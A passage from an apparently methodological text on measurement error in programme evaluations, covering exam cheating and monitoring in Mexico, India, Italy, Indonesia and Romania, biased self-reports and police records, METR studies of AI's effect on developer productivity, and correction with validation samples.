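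The method compared pupils regardless of school, so most of the possible pairs were pupils in different schools, who could not have copied from each other. Almost none of the flagged pairs were of this kind, so coincidence seldom produced enough matches to trigger the flag.

In each flagged pair, the researchers treated the pupil with the lower score on the national ninth-grade test as the copier. This rule also seems to have worked well. In the second year, copiers in the schools that rewarded everyone scored 1.9 SD higher, relative to other pupils, than they had in ninth grade. The pupils they copied from rose by 0.2 SD, and everyone else rose by 0.1 SD.

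In *Cheating and Incentives*, Martinelli, Parker and colleagues (2018) found that the number of cheats per classroom grew over time where pupils could earn money, and they suggest that pupils may have learned to cheat. In the schools that rewarded only pupils, Behrman and colleagues flagged 5.2 per cent of twelfth-graders as copiers in the first year and 17.5 per cent in the third. Where only teachers could earn money, the share of twelfth-graders flagged never rose above 4 per cent. Copying was also concentrated in a few schools. In the second year, three of the 20 schools that rewarded only pupils had 22 per cent of that group's eleventh-graders but 73 per cent of its eleventh-grade copiers.

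The table gives the third-year effects on mathematics scores, in SD, before and after Behrman and colleagues corrected for copying.

| Who could earn money | Grade 10 | Grade 11 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils, before correction | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Pupils, after correction | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Teachers, before correction | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Teachers, after correction | 0.14 | −0.02 | 0.04 |
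| Everyone, before correction | 0.83 | 1.06 | 0.90 |
| Everyone, after correction | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

The correction matters most in grade 11, where it removes 60 per cent of the effect of rewarding everyone. Before correction, that effect grew from 0.67 SD in the second year to 1.06 SD in the third, and the programme seemed to be improving with practice. After correction, the effect was 0.44 SD in the second year and 0.42 SD in the third, so the apparent improvement came from more copying.

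To correct for copying, the researchers replaced each copier's score with the score expected of a pupil with the same earlier results in a school without rewards. This assumes that copiers learned nothing from the programme, which is probably too harsh, since someone who copies a few answers may also have studied. The researchers also tried a harsher rule, which gave every copier the 25th-percentile score in the schools without rewards. The grade 11 effect of rewarding everyone then fell to 0.25 SD but was still clearly above zero. Undetected copying could inflate the estimated effect, because a pupil who copies two or three answers will not have enough matches to stand out.

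Correcting scores for copying does not remove the effects of coaching. To check for coaching, the researchers used the 30 per cent of questions that appeared on the test every year. If teachers had drilled pupils on old papers, the programme should have had a larger effect on those questions than on the rest, and it did not. That makes leaked questions unlikely, but pupils could still have practised the general style of the test. The best reason to doubt that the improvement went far beyond the programme's own test is still that twelfth-graders in the reward schools showed no clear gain on the national test.

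Paying teachers alone had almost no effect, apart from a small gain among tenth-graders in the third year. The version of the study published by Behrman and colleagues in 2015 also reports no effect from this scheme. Yet teachers in these schools were 34 to 39 percentage points more likely than those in schools without rewards to say they had helped pupils prepare for the test outside class. They may have exaggerated, as the Kenyan teachers did about homework, or they may have been coaching pupils who had no reason to listen. Behrman and colleagues suggest something like the second explanation, that a teacher's extra effort has little effect unless pupils are also trying. The teacher scheme also cost only 43 pesos per pupil in the second year, compared with 2,080 for paying pupils and 3,303 for paying everyone, so the trial did not show what spending as much on teachers alone would have achieved.

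### India: gains in subjects that paid nothing

Muralidharan and Sundararaman ran their trial in 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, India. In 100 schools, each teacher earned a bonus based on their own pupils' progress in mathematics and Telugu, the local language. In another 100, all the teachers in a school earned the same bonus, based on the whole school's progress. The remaining 100 had no bonuses. In the first year, a teacher earned 500 rupees (about 11 dollars) for each percentage point the average score rose beyond the first 5. The researchers expected the average bonus to be about 3 per cent of a year's salary.

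The researchers tried to block easy ways of raising scores without teaching. Teams of five outsiders went to each school to give the tests, checked who was taking them, and marked them at a central site the same day. A pupil who missed the final test counted as a gain of zero in the first year and a loss of 5 points in the second. No pupil who took the test could count for less than that, so a teacher had nothing to gain by keeping weak pupils at home. The researchers found two cases of cheating in the second year and dropped them from the analysis.

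All the schools also took tests in science and social studies, which did not count towards the bonus. The two bonus schemes together had these effects after two years:

| Subject | Did it count towards the bonus? | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes | 0.27 |
| Telugu | Yes | 0.17 |
| Science | No | 0.11 |
| Social studies | No | 0.18 |

Pupils also improved in science and social studies, although the model of divided effort gives reason to worry that teachers would neglect these subjects. The gains were about what we would expect from each pupil's progress in mathematics and Telugu, so teachers probably did not teach science and social studies any differently. Pupils who read better can follow more of a social studies lesson and understand more of the test questions.

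The rewarded tests included questions similar to the audit questions that Koretz recommends. About 30 per cent of the questions tested a familiar skill in an unfamiliar way, and pupils in the bonus schools gained about as much on these as on textbook-style questions. In second-year mathematics, they were 4.6 percentage points ahead on new questions and 4.4 points ahead on questions that had appeared before. They were 4.1 points ahead on multiple-choice questions and 4.7 on the others. The difference between formats was significant only on the second-year Telugu test, where pupils gained 4.2 points on multiple-choice questions and 2.7 on the rest. Some of the Telugu gain may therefore have come from better guessing.

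Glewwe and colleagues raise a similar objection to the Indian results. Some questions in the unfamiliar formats and in the unrewarded subjects were multiple-choice, so exam technique could have raised those scores too. Better technique would also explain why all four subjects improved together. The mathematics results are good evidence against this, because guessing helps little on questions without answer options. But the researchers broke down the results by format only for mathematics and Telugu, so the objection still has some force for science and social studies.

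The Indian teachers also seem to have prepared pupils specifically for the tests. In interviews, 64 per cent of those in bonus schools said they had made special preparations for the final tests, compared with 32 per cent in the other schools. They were about twice as likely to have given practice tests and three times as likely to have held extra classes outside school hours. As in Kenya, they came to work no more often than teachers in the other schools, and observers saw no difference in their lessons. Teachers in both countries seem to have responded similarly, so an evaluator could not have predicted from their behaviour which programme would raise the unrewarded scores.

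According to the Center for Global Development, a five-year evaluation found that individual bonuses improved learning however long pupils had been in the programme. The effects of group bonuses were also positive and mostly significant.

### Tanzania: bonuses and grants together

A bonus may achieve little if teachers lack the means to respond to it. *Inputs, Incentives, and Complementarities in Education* (Mbiti, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2019) tested this in Tanzania by comparing schools that received a grant, schools whose teachers could earn bonuses, and schools that had both. After two years, the grants alone had not raised test scores, but there was some evidence that the bonuses alone had. Combining them raised scores significantly, and by more than the sum of their separate effects.

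This result is plausible because a grant for books does little if teachers have no reason to use them well, and a teacher who wants to earn a bonus can do more with books than without them. A trial of bonuses alone in schools that lack basic materials may therefore underestimate what bonuses can do.

Measurement errors can combine in the same way, however. Rewarding everyone in the Mexican trial raised third-year grade 11 scores by 1.06 SD, about twice the sum of the effects of rewarding only pupils and only teachers (0.50 SD). Part of that excess was due to copying, which added 0.64 SD where everyone could earn money but only 0.26 SD where just pupils could. After correction for copying, the combined scheme still raised scores by more than the two separate schemes added together (0.42 SD against 0.23 SD), but the excess had shrunk from 0.56 SD to 0.19 SD. An evaluator who finds that two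 programmes work better together therefore needs to check the scores under the combination, even if the scores under each programme alone are sound.

### Why gains spread in some trials and not in others

The Kenyan and Indian trials are the most natural pair to compare because both paid primary school teachers for test scores. Teacher idleness does not distinguish the two trials, although it is part of Muralidharan and Sundararaman's explanation for why bonuses could work in India. Kenyan teachers were absent about 20 per cent of the time, nearly as much as Indian teachers, and were often in the staff room when they should have been in class. The size of the reward does not distinguish the trials either. A Kenyan prize was worth roughly 2 to 4 per cent of a year's salary, although about half of the schools won nothing.

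Group rewards may explain part of the difference. In India, individual bonuses raised rewarded scores by 0.28 SD after two years and group bonuses by 0.15, about the same as the 0.14 on the Kenyan government exam. A teacher who shares a reward with colleagues has less reason to work for it, and the Kenyan schools had about twelve teachers each, compared with three in India. But a weaker incentive would lead to smaller gains on both exams, so it does not explain why the Kenyan gain did not appear on the charity's exam.

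The design of the reward is a better explanation. In Kenya, the easiest way to improve a school's result was to get more pupils to sit the exam, which was almost entirely multiple-choice. The Indian formula gave little reward for getting an absent pupil to turn up, and most questions on the Indian tests were not multiple-choice. In the worked example, this is like reducing the points gained from test-specific effort from 3 towards 1. Teachers then have to do more real teaching to earn the same bonus, even if they care only about the money.

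Neither trial was designed to test this explanation, and the schools differed in many other ways. The trials also checked for inflation differently. The Kenyan charity's exam covered mostly the same subjects in a different format, which is a good way to detect exam technique. The unrewarded tests in India covered different subjects, so they were better suited to detecting whether teachers neglected the rest of the curriculum and poorly suited to detecting exam technique. Some of the difference may also be chance, since the confidence interval for the Kenyan charity's exam reaches 0.11 SD, the estimated gain in science in the Indian trial.

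The rewards in India may also have been small enough to encourage teaching without making coaching worthwhile, like the bonus of 0.2 in the example. The trial paid every teacher at the same rate, so it cannot show whether a larger bonus would have distorted the scores. Muralidharan and Sundararaman say the right size for a bonus is still uncertain and warn that a large one would make distortions more likely. A government that adopted their scheme but tripled the bonus would therefore need to check the scores again.

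Outsiders gave the tests in both Mexico and India, with about one outsider per class. Mexican pupils could still earn money by copying from a neighbor, whereas Indian pupils earned nothing from the test and so had much less reason to copy.

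## Experiments that change who supervises and marks the test

The trials in Kenya, Mexico, India and Tanzania varied the reward for high scores, which could change both what pupils learned and how accurately the tests recorded it. Researchers can also leave the teaching alone and vary only the recording. Suppose a school authority sends outside supervisors to randomly chosen schools on the morning of a test. The supervisors arrive too late to affect what pupils know, so the true effect in the bias identity is zero:

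average score with supervisors − average score without = mean error with supervisors − mean error without

If pupils average 60 points with supervisors and 66 without them, ordinary testing inflates scores by 6 points more than supervised testing does. If the supervised scores are 2 points too high, ordinary testing inflates scores by 8 points in total.

### Outside monitors in Italy

Italy made national tests in mathematics and Italian compulsory in primary schools in 2009. A government agency, INVALSI, runs the tests, but local teachers supervise them, mark the open-ended questions and copy each pupil's answers by hand onto machine-readable sheets. Teachers usually do the copying after school hours, without overtime pay. INVALSI also sends paid monitors, who are retired teachers and principals from elsewhere, to about 20 per cent of institutions (groups of schools that share a principal),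 chosen at random. The monitors watch the test and copy out the answers for some classes.

*In a Small Moment* (Angrist, Battistin and Vuri, 2017) covers about 140,000 second- and fifth-grade classes in Italy over three school years. A statistical flag for suspicious answers, similar to the one in Chicago, marked mathematics results as manipulated in about 14 per cent of classes in the South and 2 per cent elsewhere. Having a monitor at the institution cut these shares by 6.2 and 1.0 percentage points. It also lowered average mathematics scores by 0.18 SD in the South and 0.075 SD elsewhere, and Italian-language scores by 0.13 and 0.05 SD.

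A monitor usually watched only one class per grade, so the effect on that class was larger than the effect on the school's average. Bertoni, Brunello and Rocco (2012), in *When the Cat is Near, the Mice Won’t Play*, estimated it from fifth-grade mathematics results in 2010. In schools without a monitor, southern pupils got 66.8 per cent of answers right and northern pupils 63.9 per cent. A monitor in the room lowered the average by 6.0 points in the South and 1.7 in the North, which would put the North ahead by 62.2 to 60.8. Angrist and colleagues found that monitors were much more likely to be in large classes, so the classes were probably not chosen purely at random. Bertoni and colleagues adjusted for class size, but comparing whole institutions with and without a monitor is still safer.

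The monitors also reveal the share of false records, which school authorities normally don't know. In *Counting rotten apples*, Battistin, De Nadai and Vuri used this share to bound true average scores, much as Horowitz and Manski did for household incomes. They too found that correcting the scores reversed the regional rankings.

### The class-size cap as an instrument

Angrist and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether pupils learn more in smaller classes. Comparing large and small classes does not reliably show this, because schools do not choose class sizes at random. For example, an Italian principal may shrink a class that includes a disabled pupil. The researchers therefore needed an instrument, something that changes class size but is otherwise unrelated to how well pupils would do.

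They used the legal cap on class size, which was 25 pupils and later 27. If a school has 50 pupils in a grade, a cap of 25 allows two classes of 25. One more pupil means three classes of 17. Pupils in a grade of 51 are unlikely to be much abler than pupils in a grade of 50, so a jump in scores at this point suggests an effect of class size. In general,

predicted class size = pupils in the grade ÷ smallest number of classes that the cap allows

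Economists call this Maimonides' Rule, after the medieval scholar who discussed a similar limit.

Schools did not follow the rule exactly, and many split classes early. In the South, each extra pupil in the predicted class size raised the actual class size by only 0.43 pupils. The researchers therefore divided the change in scores per predicted pupil by 0.43 to get the effect of one extra pupil in the actual class.

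By this method, having ten fewer pupils in a class raised mathematics scores by 0.13 SD in the South and 0.04 SD in the rest of Italy. It also raised the share of classes flagged for manipulation, by 4.7 percentage points in the South and 0.5 points elsewhere. From the scores alone, an education minister could easily have seen a reason to spend money on smaller classes in the South, the country's poorest region.

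### Separating learning from manipulation

The cap cannot show how much of the gain was learning, because it changes class size and manipulation together. The monitors are a second instrument, which changes manipulation but not class size. With both, the researchers could split the recorded effect:

recorded effect of class size = effect on learning + (effect on manipulation × effect of manipulation on scores)

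For mathematics in the South, monitors reduced the share of classes flagged for manipulation by 6.2 percentage points and lowered scores by 0.18 SD. Dividing 0.18 by 0.062 implies that manipulation raises a class's average score by about 2.9 SD. Reducing class size by ten pupils made manipulation 4.7 percentage points more common, which would raise average scores by about 0.136 SD (0.047 × 2.9). The recorded gain from smaller classes was 0.129 SD, so manipulation can account for all of it without any improvement in learning.

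The table applies this calculation to both subjects and shows the gain, in SD, from having ten fewer pupils. The rows may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| | Recorded gain | Due to manipulation | Left for learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, South | 0.129 | 0.136 | −0.006 |
| Italian, South | 0.094 | 0.106 | −0.013 |
| Mathematics, rest of Italy | 0.042 | 0.039 | 0.003 |
| Italian, rest of Italy | 0.022 | 0.027 | −0.005 |

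Angrist and colleagues conclude that manipulation explains the whole gain. Their estimates are less precise for the South, where the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect on mathematics learning runs from about −0.09 to 0.08 SD. For Italy as a whole, their most precise estimate for mathematics rules out a gain of more than about 0.04 SD from having ten fewer pupils, which would be small for such an expensive change.

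A simpler comparison supports the same conclusion. At southern institutions, having ten fewer pupils raised mathematics scores by 0.14 SD without a monitor but by only 0.03 SD with one, an estimate statistically indistinguishable from zero.

An effect of 2.9 SD is implausibly large, and the equivalent figure for mathematics outside the South is 7.3 SD. The estimates are probably this large because the flag misses some manipulated classes and includes some honest ones, so it understates how much manipulation the monitors prevented. This does not affect the split between learning and manipulation. If the flag picks up only half of any change in manipulation, the estimated effect of manipulation on scores doubles and the estimated effect of class size on manipulation halves, so their product stays the same.

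This works only if the flag is equally accurate in large and small classes. If honest small classes were flagged more often than honest large ones, the method would count some real learning as manipulation. Angrist and colleagues reply that outside the South the flagged share hardly changes when enrolment crosses the cap, so classes do not seem to be flagged just for being small.

### Why teachers filled in the answers

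Pupils had little reason to cheat, because INVALSI never discloses individual scores, even to the pupils. Copying unnoticed should also be easier in a large class, yet manipulation was more common in small ones. The manipulation therefore more likely came from the teachers who transcribed the answers.

Teachers had little to gain from high scores, since their pay and promotion hardly depended on performance. Angrist and colleagues think most of those who manipulated scores were avoiding work, and an earlier version of the study describes the problem as "teacher shirking more than teacher cheating". They estimated that manipulated classes scored close to 100 per cent on questions of every difficulty, as if teachers had copied an answer key onto every sheet. A teacher who wanted better results at little risk would have corrected only the hard questions. Survey researchers use the term "curbstoning"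 for something similar, when an interviewer fills in questionnaires without visiting anyone.

Laziness is probably only part of the explanation. Teachers who filled in the right answers presumably also cared a little about how the class looked, because filling in answers at random would have saved as much effort. Bertoni and colleagues think teachers were under considerable pressure, because principals could publish school results and the government of the time wanted to use the tests to help judge teachers.

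Results for older pupils suggest that manipulation does not always increase with the stakes. Bertoni, Brunello and colleagues (2019), in *External Monitors and Score Manipulation in Italian Schools*, found that a monitor at the institution lowered the share of correct mathematics answers by 5.4 per cent in fifth grade, but by only 0.9 per cent in eighth grade, where the test counts towards pupils' final marks. They suggest that schools may already supervise the eighth-grade test more strictly, or that monitors may find it harder to stop pupils with a strong reason to cheat.

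The estimates show that manipulation falls as classes grow, and it seems to be safer in small classes. INVALSI lets teachers enlist colleagues to help with the marking and copying, and they are more likely to do so for a large class. A teacher with 25 sheets may therefore have a colleague present who would notice manipulation, while a teacher with 15 can fill them in alone. A false sheet also raises the average less in a larger class. But larger classes give teachers more work to avoid, so theory alone does not predict the direction of the effect. The explanation about colleagues rests on anecdotes and conversations with administrators.

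### Whether a monitor changes more than the record

All of this assumes that a monitor affects scores only by preventing manipulation. A stranger in the room might also make ten-year-olds nervous, which would lower their scores even if nobody had cheated.

INVALSI asked fifth-graders how they felt during the test. In schools without a monitor, 19.2 per cent agreed that they had been too nervous to find the answers, and the figure was 0.9 percentage points lower in monitored classes. Monitored pupils were also no more likely to say they had felt anxious beforehand. The spread of scores is further evidence that nerves do not explain the lower scores in monitored classes. In the South, a monitor lowered the 25th percentile of a class's mathematics scores by 7.6 points and the 75th by 5.1. Manipulation would produce this pattern, because weak pupils gain most from a false answer sheet, but it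 is less clear why nerves would.

Monitors may have lowered scores partly by making pupils nervous, which would weaken the conclusion about class size. Suppose that nerves caused the entire effect of monitors outside the South, 0.075 SD in mathematics, and that southern pupils were equally nervous. Manipulation would then account for only 0.105 of the 0.18 SD drop in the South. Repeating the calculation with this figure attributes 0.08 SD of the recorded gain to manipulation and 0.05 SD to learning, so manipulation would still explain about three-fifths of the gain, even under this unfavourable assumption. If pupils instead tried harder in front of a stranger, their extra effort would have hidden some of the manipulation, and its true effect would be larger than estimated.

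The monitors also affected the information about pupils' families, which school staff filled in more carefully when a monitor came. In the South, the mother's occupation was missing for 19.4 per cent of pupils without a monitor, and the share was about 3 percentage points lower with one. Monitored schools also appeared to have slightly more employed mothers. An evaluator who used these records to check the lottery would have found differences between the groups and might have wrongly concluded that the lottery had failed. Class size and enrolment, which come from administrative records, were well balanced between the groups.

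A monitor's visit could also affect scores in later years. INVALSI draws a new random sample every year, so the 2019 study could compare schools by when they last had a monitor. One year after a visit, the share of correct answers in mathematics was still 0.7 per cent lower, about a seventh of the immediate effect, and INVALSI's index of cheating was 12 per cent lower. In the smallest institutions, the share of correct answers was 4.4 per cent lower. Teachers may have learned to mark properly, or may have feared that a sudden recovery in scores would look suspicious.

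Both effects had disappeared after two years, as Bertoni and Brunello (2021) also report in *Does monitoring deter future cheating*. Scores did not end up higher once the old marking habits returned, as they should have if honest results had led to better teaching. But a single visit provides only weak evidence about the effects of permanent supervision.

### Computer-based exams in Indonesia

In 2015, the Indonesian government began a permanent move to computer-based national exams because teachers and pupils in many schools had shared answers. According to SMERU (2020), an Indonesian research institute, the new system takes questions directly from a server and gives each pupil a unique version, which makes a leaked answer sheet useless.

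Schools switched at different times between 2015 and 2019. *Using technology to prevent fraud in high stakes national school examinations* (Berkhout, Pradhan and colleagues, 2024) used this timing to estimate that the switch lowered scores by 0.5 SD. The government did not assign the dates by lottery, so the estimate is less reliable than the Italian ones. Still, scores fell further in schools whose earlier answers had looked suspicious, as we would expect if the computers had prevented cheating.

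Berkhout and colleagues found that scores fell by similar amounts in schools with and without access to a computer lab. This is evidence against the rival explanation that pupils did badly mainly because they were not used to computers. If that were true, scores should have fallen more in schools without a lab.

Scores also fell in schools that still used paper if many other schools in the district had switched to computers. *From Cheating to Learning*, an earlier version of the study by Suryadarma, Pradhan and colleagues, suggests that the computers made cheating less socially acceptable. An evaluator who used those paper schools as a comparison group would underestimate how much computers reduced cheating, because cheating had fallen there too.

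The earlier version, which covers junior secondary schools, also reports that scores rebounded within two years. Pupils and teachers may have worked harder once they could no longer rely on shared answers. If so, only the initial drop measures the old error, because later scores include some new learning. But pupils may also have got used to the computers or found new ways to cheat. Exam scores alone cannot show which happened, but an independent test before and after the switch would help.

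### Cameras in Romania

Romania's high-school exit exam, the Baccalaureate, had become notorious for bribery and cheating. In 2011 the government began a campaign that put cameras in exam rooms and threatened teachers and pupils with credible penalties. Borcan, Lindahl and Mitrut (2017), in *Fighting Corruption in Education*, found that the campaign reduced corruption and that the threats worked better where there were cameras. Some counties installed cameras in 2011 and others in 2012, and the researchers had exam results from 2009 to 2012 for both groups. Because the threats applied nationally, comparing the two groups shows the added effect of the cameras, not the effect of the whole campaign.

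After the campaign, the gap in scores between poor and better-off pupils widened. Cheating may have been hiding part of an existing gap, in which case curbing it widened the gap in scores without changing what anyone knew. But the campaign was public, and better-off families could have responded by paying for more tuition, which would have widened the gap in knowledge too. In Italy, the monitors appeared on the day of the test, so families had no chance to respond this way.

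### Retests and tablets in India

Official tests in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh cover more than 6 million pupils a year. *Myths of Official Measurement* (Singh and Berg, 2024) compared the same pupils' answers to the same questions on the official test and on an independent one. Achievement appeared twice as high on the official test. Within schools, the exaggeration was smaller in grades where pupils had several different test booklets and outsiders did the marking.

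*Using tablet-based testing to reduce cheating in large-scale student assessments* (Singh, 2020) describes an experiment that tested a remedy in more than 2,400 schools in another state, Andhra Pradesh. Two-thirds of the schools gave the test on tablets brought by a visiting education official, and the rest gave it on paper. Outside supervisors then retested pupils in some schools from each group.

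*Myths of Official Measurement* (Singh 2020) used a retest to audit both paper-based and tablet-based tests, a check the Italian experiment lacked. The paper-based tests severely exaggerated achievement in both government and private schools, while the tablet-based tests showed no sign of exaggeration. As in Italy, the inflation arose without strong incentives.

Central markers graded the paper tests in Andhra Pradesh, so marking cannot have been the main problem. Teachers who supervised the tests must have helped pupils, let them copy, or changed answers before the papers left the school. Central marking did not prevent this, though it would have prevented much of the manipulation in Italy, where teachers falsified the answer sheets after the test. A visiting official came with the tablets, so the experiment does not show whether a government could get the same accuracy by sending the tablets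 alone.

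## Self-reports, official records and correction with validation samples

Test scores in Italy and Andhra Pradesh were too high although hardly anyone stood to gain from them. The same kind of error can arise without a test. Many evaluations rely on interview answers or on records that officials keep for their own purposes, and a programme can affect both without giving anyone a reason to cheat.

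### Girls' reports of violence in Kenya

*Robust Designs for Prospective Randomized Trials Surveying Sensitive Topics* (Rosenman, Friedberg and Baiocchi, 2021) draws on a trial in Nairobi of a programme to prevent sexual violence against adolescent girls. The girls reported the main outcomes in a survey. Some girls who have experienced violence will say that they have not, because they fear the consequences, feel ashamed or are unsure what counts as violence. A prevention programme could change any of these reasons. For example, a girl who learns in a class that what happened to her was an assault may report it for the first time.

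Rosenman and colleagues assume that the programme does not change how any girl answers. The error can still differ between the arms, because the programme changes which girls have something to report.

Suppose that of every 100 girls, 10 will experience violence with or without the programme and another 10 will experience it only without the programme. Two of the first 10 would never report it. Six of the second 10 would never report it, perhaps because they feel they could have prevented it and are ashamed. Without the programme, 20 girls experience violence and 12 report it. With the programme, 10 experience it and 8 report it. Violence has halved, but reported violence has fallen by only a third. No girl has become more willing to report, but the share of victims who report has risen from 60 to 80 per cent because most of the girls the programme protected would not have reported.

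If the programme also persuaded the last two victims to report the violence, the recorded fall would shrink from 4 girls to 2. If it made victims feel they should have avoided the violence, more of them might not report it, and the recorded fall would grow. Rosenman and colleagues calculate how many participants a trial needs if a given share misreport in the most damaging way. Recruiting that many reduces the risk of missing a real effect, but it does not address misreporting that the programme causes.

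### Land and salt

A programme can also bias an evaluation by making records more accurate. Deutschmann and Tjernström's *Measurement error, validation data, and program evaluation* compares how much land Kenyan farmers in a field experiment said they had cultivated with GPS measurements. Treated farmers misreported their land by less on average. Using the GPS measurements, the programme's estimated effect on the logarithm of maize output was 0.36, or an increase of about 43 per cent. Using the farmers' own figures, the difference in reporting reduced the estimate by more than half, to 0.16, or about 17 per cent.

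Diet trials could have the opposite problem, if people under-report what they eat to look compliant. Aaby and Siddique simulated trials using realistic errors from an earlier study of high blood pressure, and found that such errors can bias the estimated effect and make a real effect harder to detect. One of their remedies, a larger sample, makes the effect easier to detect but doesn't reduce the bias.

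The PREMIER trial allows a direct check on self-reports because it measured sodium in participants' urine as well as asking what they had eaten. It randomly assigned 810 people to standard care or to one of two programmes of advice on diet and behaviour. *Transportability of Outcome Measurement Error Correction* uses the 670 people who had both measurements after 18 months. People understated their sodium intake both under standard care and in the advice programmes. The mean error under standard care was about −0.31 in the study's units, but the difference in error between the standard care and advice groups was only about 0.03 and could have been due to chance. The errors were therefore large but biased the comparison only slightly. Evaluators should not assume that treatment badly biases every self-report, though without the urine samples they would not have known that the bias in PREMIER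 was small.

### Crimes that police record

A crime enters the official figures only if somebody reports it and an officer records it. A programme that makes people trust the police more can therefore raise recorded crime while actual crime falls, as happened with recorded bullying in the anti-bullying example.

Pressure on the police can have the opposite effect. Suppose a city's police normally record 500 burglaries a year and solve 100 of them. If officers stop recording 100 of the hardest cases, recorded burglary falls to 400. The clearance rate, which is the share of recorded crimes that the police solve, rises from 20 to 25 per cent. Both figures improve even though the police still solve only 100 burglaries.

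In *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime, Measurement, and Justice*, Adamson and Rentschler use an economic model to show that clearance rates can mislead even when officers record every case. An officer in the model divides a fixed budget between patrolling and investigating, earns a bonus for each crime cleared and pays a penalty for punishing an innocent person. Because punishing the wrong person still clears the crime, a change in the incentives can raise the clearance rate while thefts and wrongful punishments both increase. They also argue that officers under too much scrutiny may police less, so that crime rises while reported crime falls.

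They cite a Miami Herald report in which a police officer said colleagues were told to arrest black passers-by with criminal records and blame them for unsolved burglaries. The officer said the aim was a clearance rate of 100 per cent. The case shows how severe the abuse can be, but neither it nor the model shows how often policing reforms distort crime figures.

An evaluator can avoid relying on police records by asking a random sample of households whether they have been burgled. This works as an audit measure for burglary because most victims will tell an interviewer about it. It works less well for domestic violence, because the fear and shame that keep victims from calling the police may also keep them from telling an interviewer.

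### How much time AI saves programmers

The people in these examples were reporting facts about themselves. Reporting the effect of a treatment is much harder, because it means imagining what would have happened without it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested how well programmers can do this. In the study, run by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI tools on each task.

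| Effect of AI on the time a task took | Change |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast beforehand | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Comparison of logged times | +19% |

The developers were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the times they later logged, both with and without AI. Yet they were wrong about whether AI saved time. A measure can therefore rank individual outcomes reasonably well and still give the wrong sign for a treatment effect.

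The logged times were also self-reports, since developers noted how long they had spent on each task. But noting how long you worked is easier than guessing how long you would have worked without AI, and Becker and colleagues had screen recordings for many of the tasks. They labelled 143 hours of recordings to see how developers spent their time, and dropped those that differed from the logged time by more than 20 per cent. Dropping them was reasonable for studying activities, but an evaluator checking the logs would keep them and test whether the discrepancies were larger when developers used AI.

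Developers' time logs became less reliable as AI tools improved. The second trial in METR (2026) began in August 2025, when developers were starting to use AI agents that work on their own for a while. A developer who turns to another task while an agent is working has to decide which of those minutes to log. This problem arises mostly when AI is allowed, so measurement error could easily differ between tasks with and without AI.

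Selection was a bigger problem in the second trial. Between 30 and 50 per cent of developers said they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Among developers returning from the first trial, AI appeared to cut the time per task by 18 per cent, with a confidence interval from a 38 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase. Among new recruits the reduction was 4 per cent. Both reductions could have been due to chance. METR thought the real saving was probably larger, because the missing tasks were the ones where developers expected AI to help most.

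Surveys give much larger figures. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers in February to April 2026 how AI had changed their work. The median answers were that AI made them 3 times as fast but increased the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. METR's own staff, who knew about the mistaken estimates in the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. Two of them had public results that METR could see, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain in value.

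Reported gains in speed can differ from gains in value even if everybody answers accurately, because AI changes which tasks people do. Suppose a researcher used to spend 40 hours a week on experiments. With AI, the researcher spends 35 hours on experiments, which go no faster than before, and 5 hours making interactive charts that would have taken 50 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 85 hours without AI, so the researcher can truthfully report being more than twice as fast. But if the charts are worth only as much as 7 hours of experiments, the value of the week's work has risen by 5 per cent. For this reason, METR distinguishes the effect of AI on old tasks, on new tasks and on value. If an evaluator uses speed to measure value, most of this researcher's measured gain will be error.

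METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids both problems by giving all participants the same task of making a program for training an AI model run faster. Researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, for eight hours of active work. With Fable 5, participants needed about 4.4 hours to match what participants with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The outcome is the program's running time, which nobody has to estimate from memory. However, this pilot compares only two AI models on one task and does not show how much either would help in ordinary work.

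### Correcting the record

An evaluator who cannot afford a trusted measurement for everyone can take one for some people and use it to correct the rest. The people with both measurements are the validation sample. Nab and colleagues describe a method in which the evaluator fits a straight line in each arm to show how the record depends on the truth:

average record = intercept + slope × true outcome

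Reading that line backwards turns the arm's average record into an estimate of its average true outcome:

average true outcome = (average record − intercept) ÷ slope

Suppose a trial tests a programme to reduce salt intake. People in standard care report eating 7.4 grams a day on average, and people in the programme report 5.8, which is 1.6 grams less. The researchers also measure salt in the urine of some people in each arm and regress reported intake on measured intake. In standard care, people who eat a lot of salt understate it badly, so the slope is only 0.6. The programme teaches people to judge portions, which raises the slope to 0.8, but it also makes them want to look compliant, which lowers the intercept.

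| | Average report (g) | Intercept | Slope | Estimated true average (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | 7.4 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 9.0 |
| Salt programme | 5.8 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 8.0 |

The programme reduced salt by 1 gram, so the reports exaggerated its effect by 60 per cent.

Using a separate line for each arm matters. If the researchers had validated only people in standard care and used that group's line for everyone, they would have estimated the treated average as (5.8 − 2.0) ÷ 0.6, or 6.3 grams. The programme would then seem to have cut salt by 2.7 grams, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure of 1.6.

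Deutschmann and Tjernström used a simpler version of the correction, which subtracts the estimated average error in each arm. They repeatedly drew validation samples of 10, 20 or 30 per cent of their farmers and pretended to have GPS measurements only for those. The corrected effects averaged 0.35 to 0.36 at all three sample sizes, almost exactly the GPS result.

### How many people to validate

Even when a method shows little bias on average over thousands of simulated samples, its estimate can be well off for a real evaluator, who has only one validation sample.

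Nab and colleagues tested the correction on simulated trials of 400 women, with the same treatment-dependent error that had nearly doubled the measured benefit of iron. They used validation samples of 10 to 50 women from outside the trial, half of whom had taken iron. The validation sample size needed depended on R², the share of the variation in the readings that the true levels explain.

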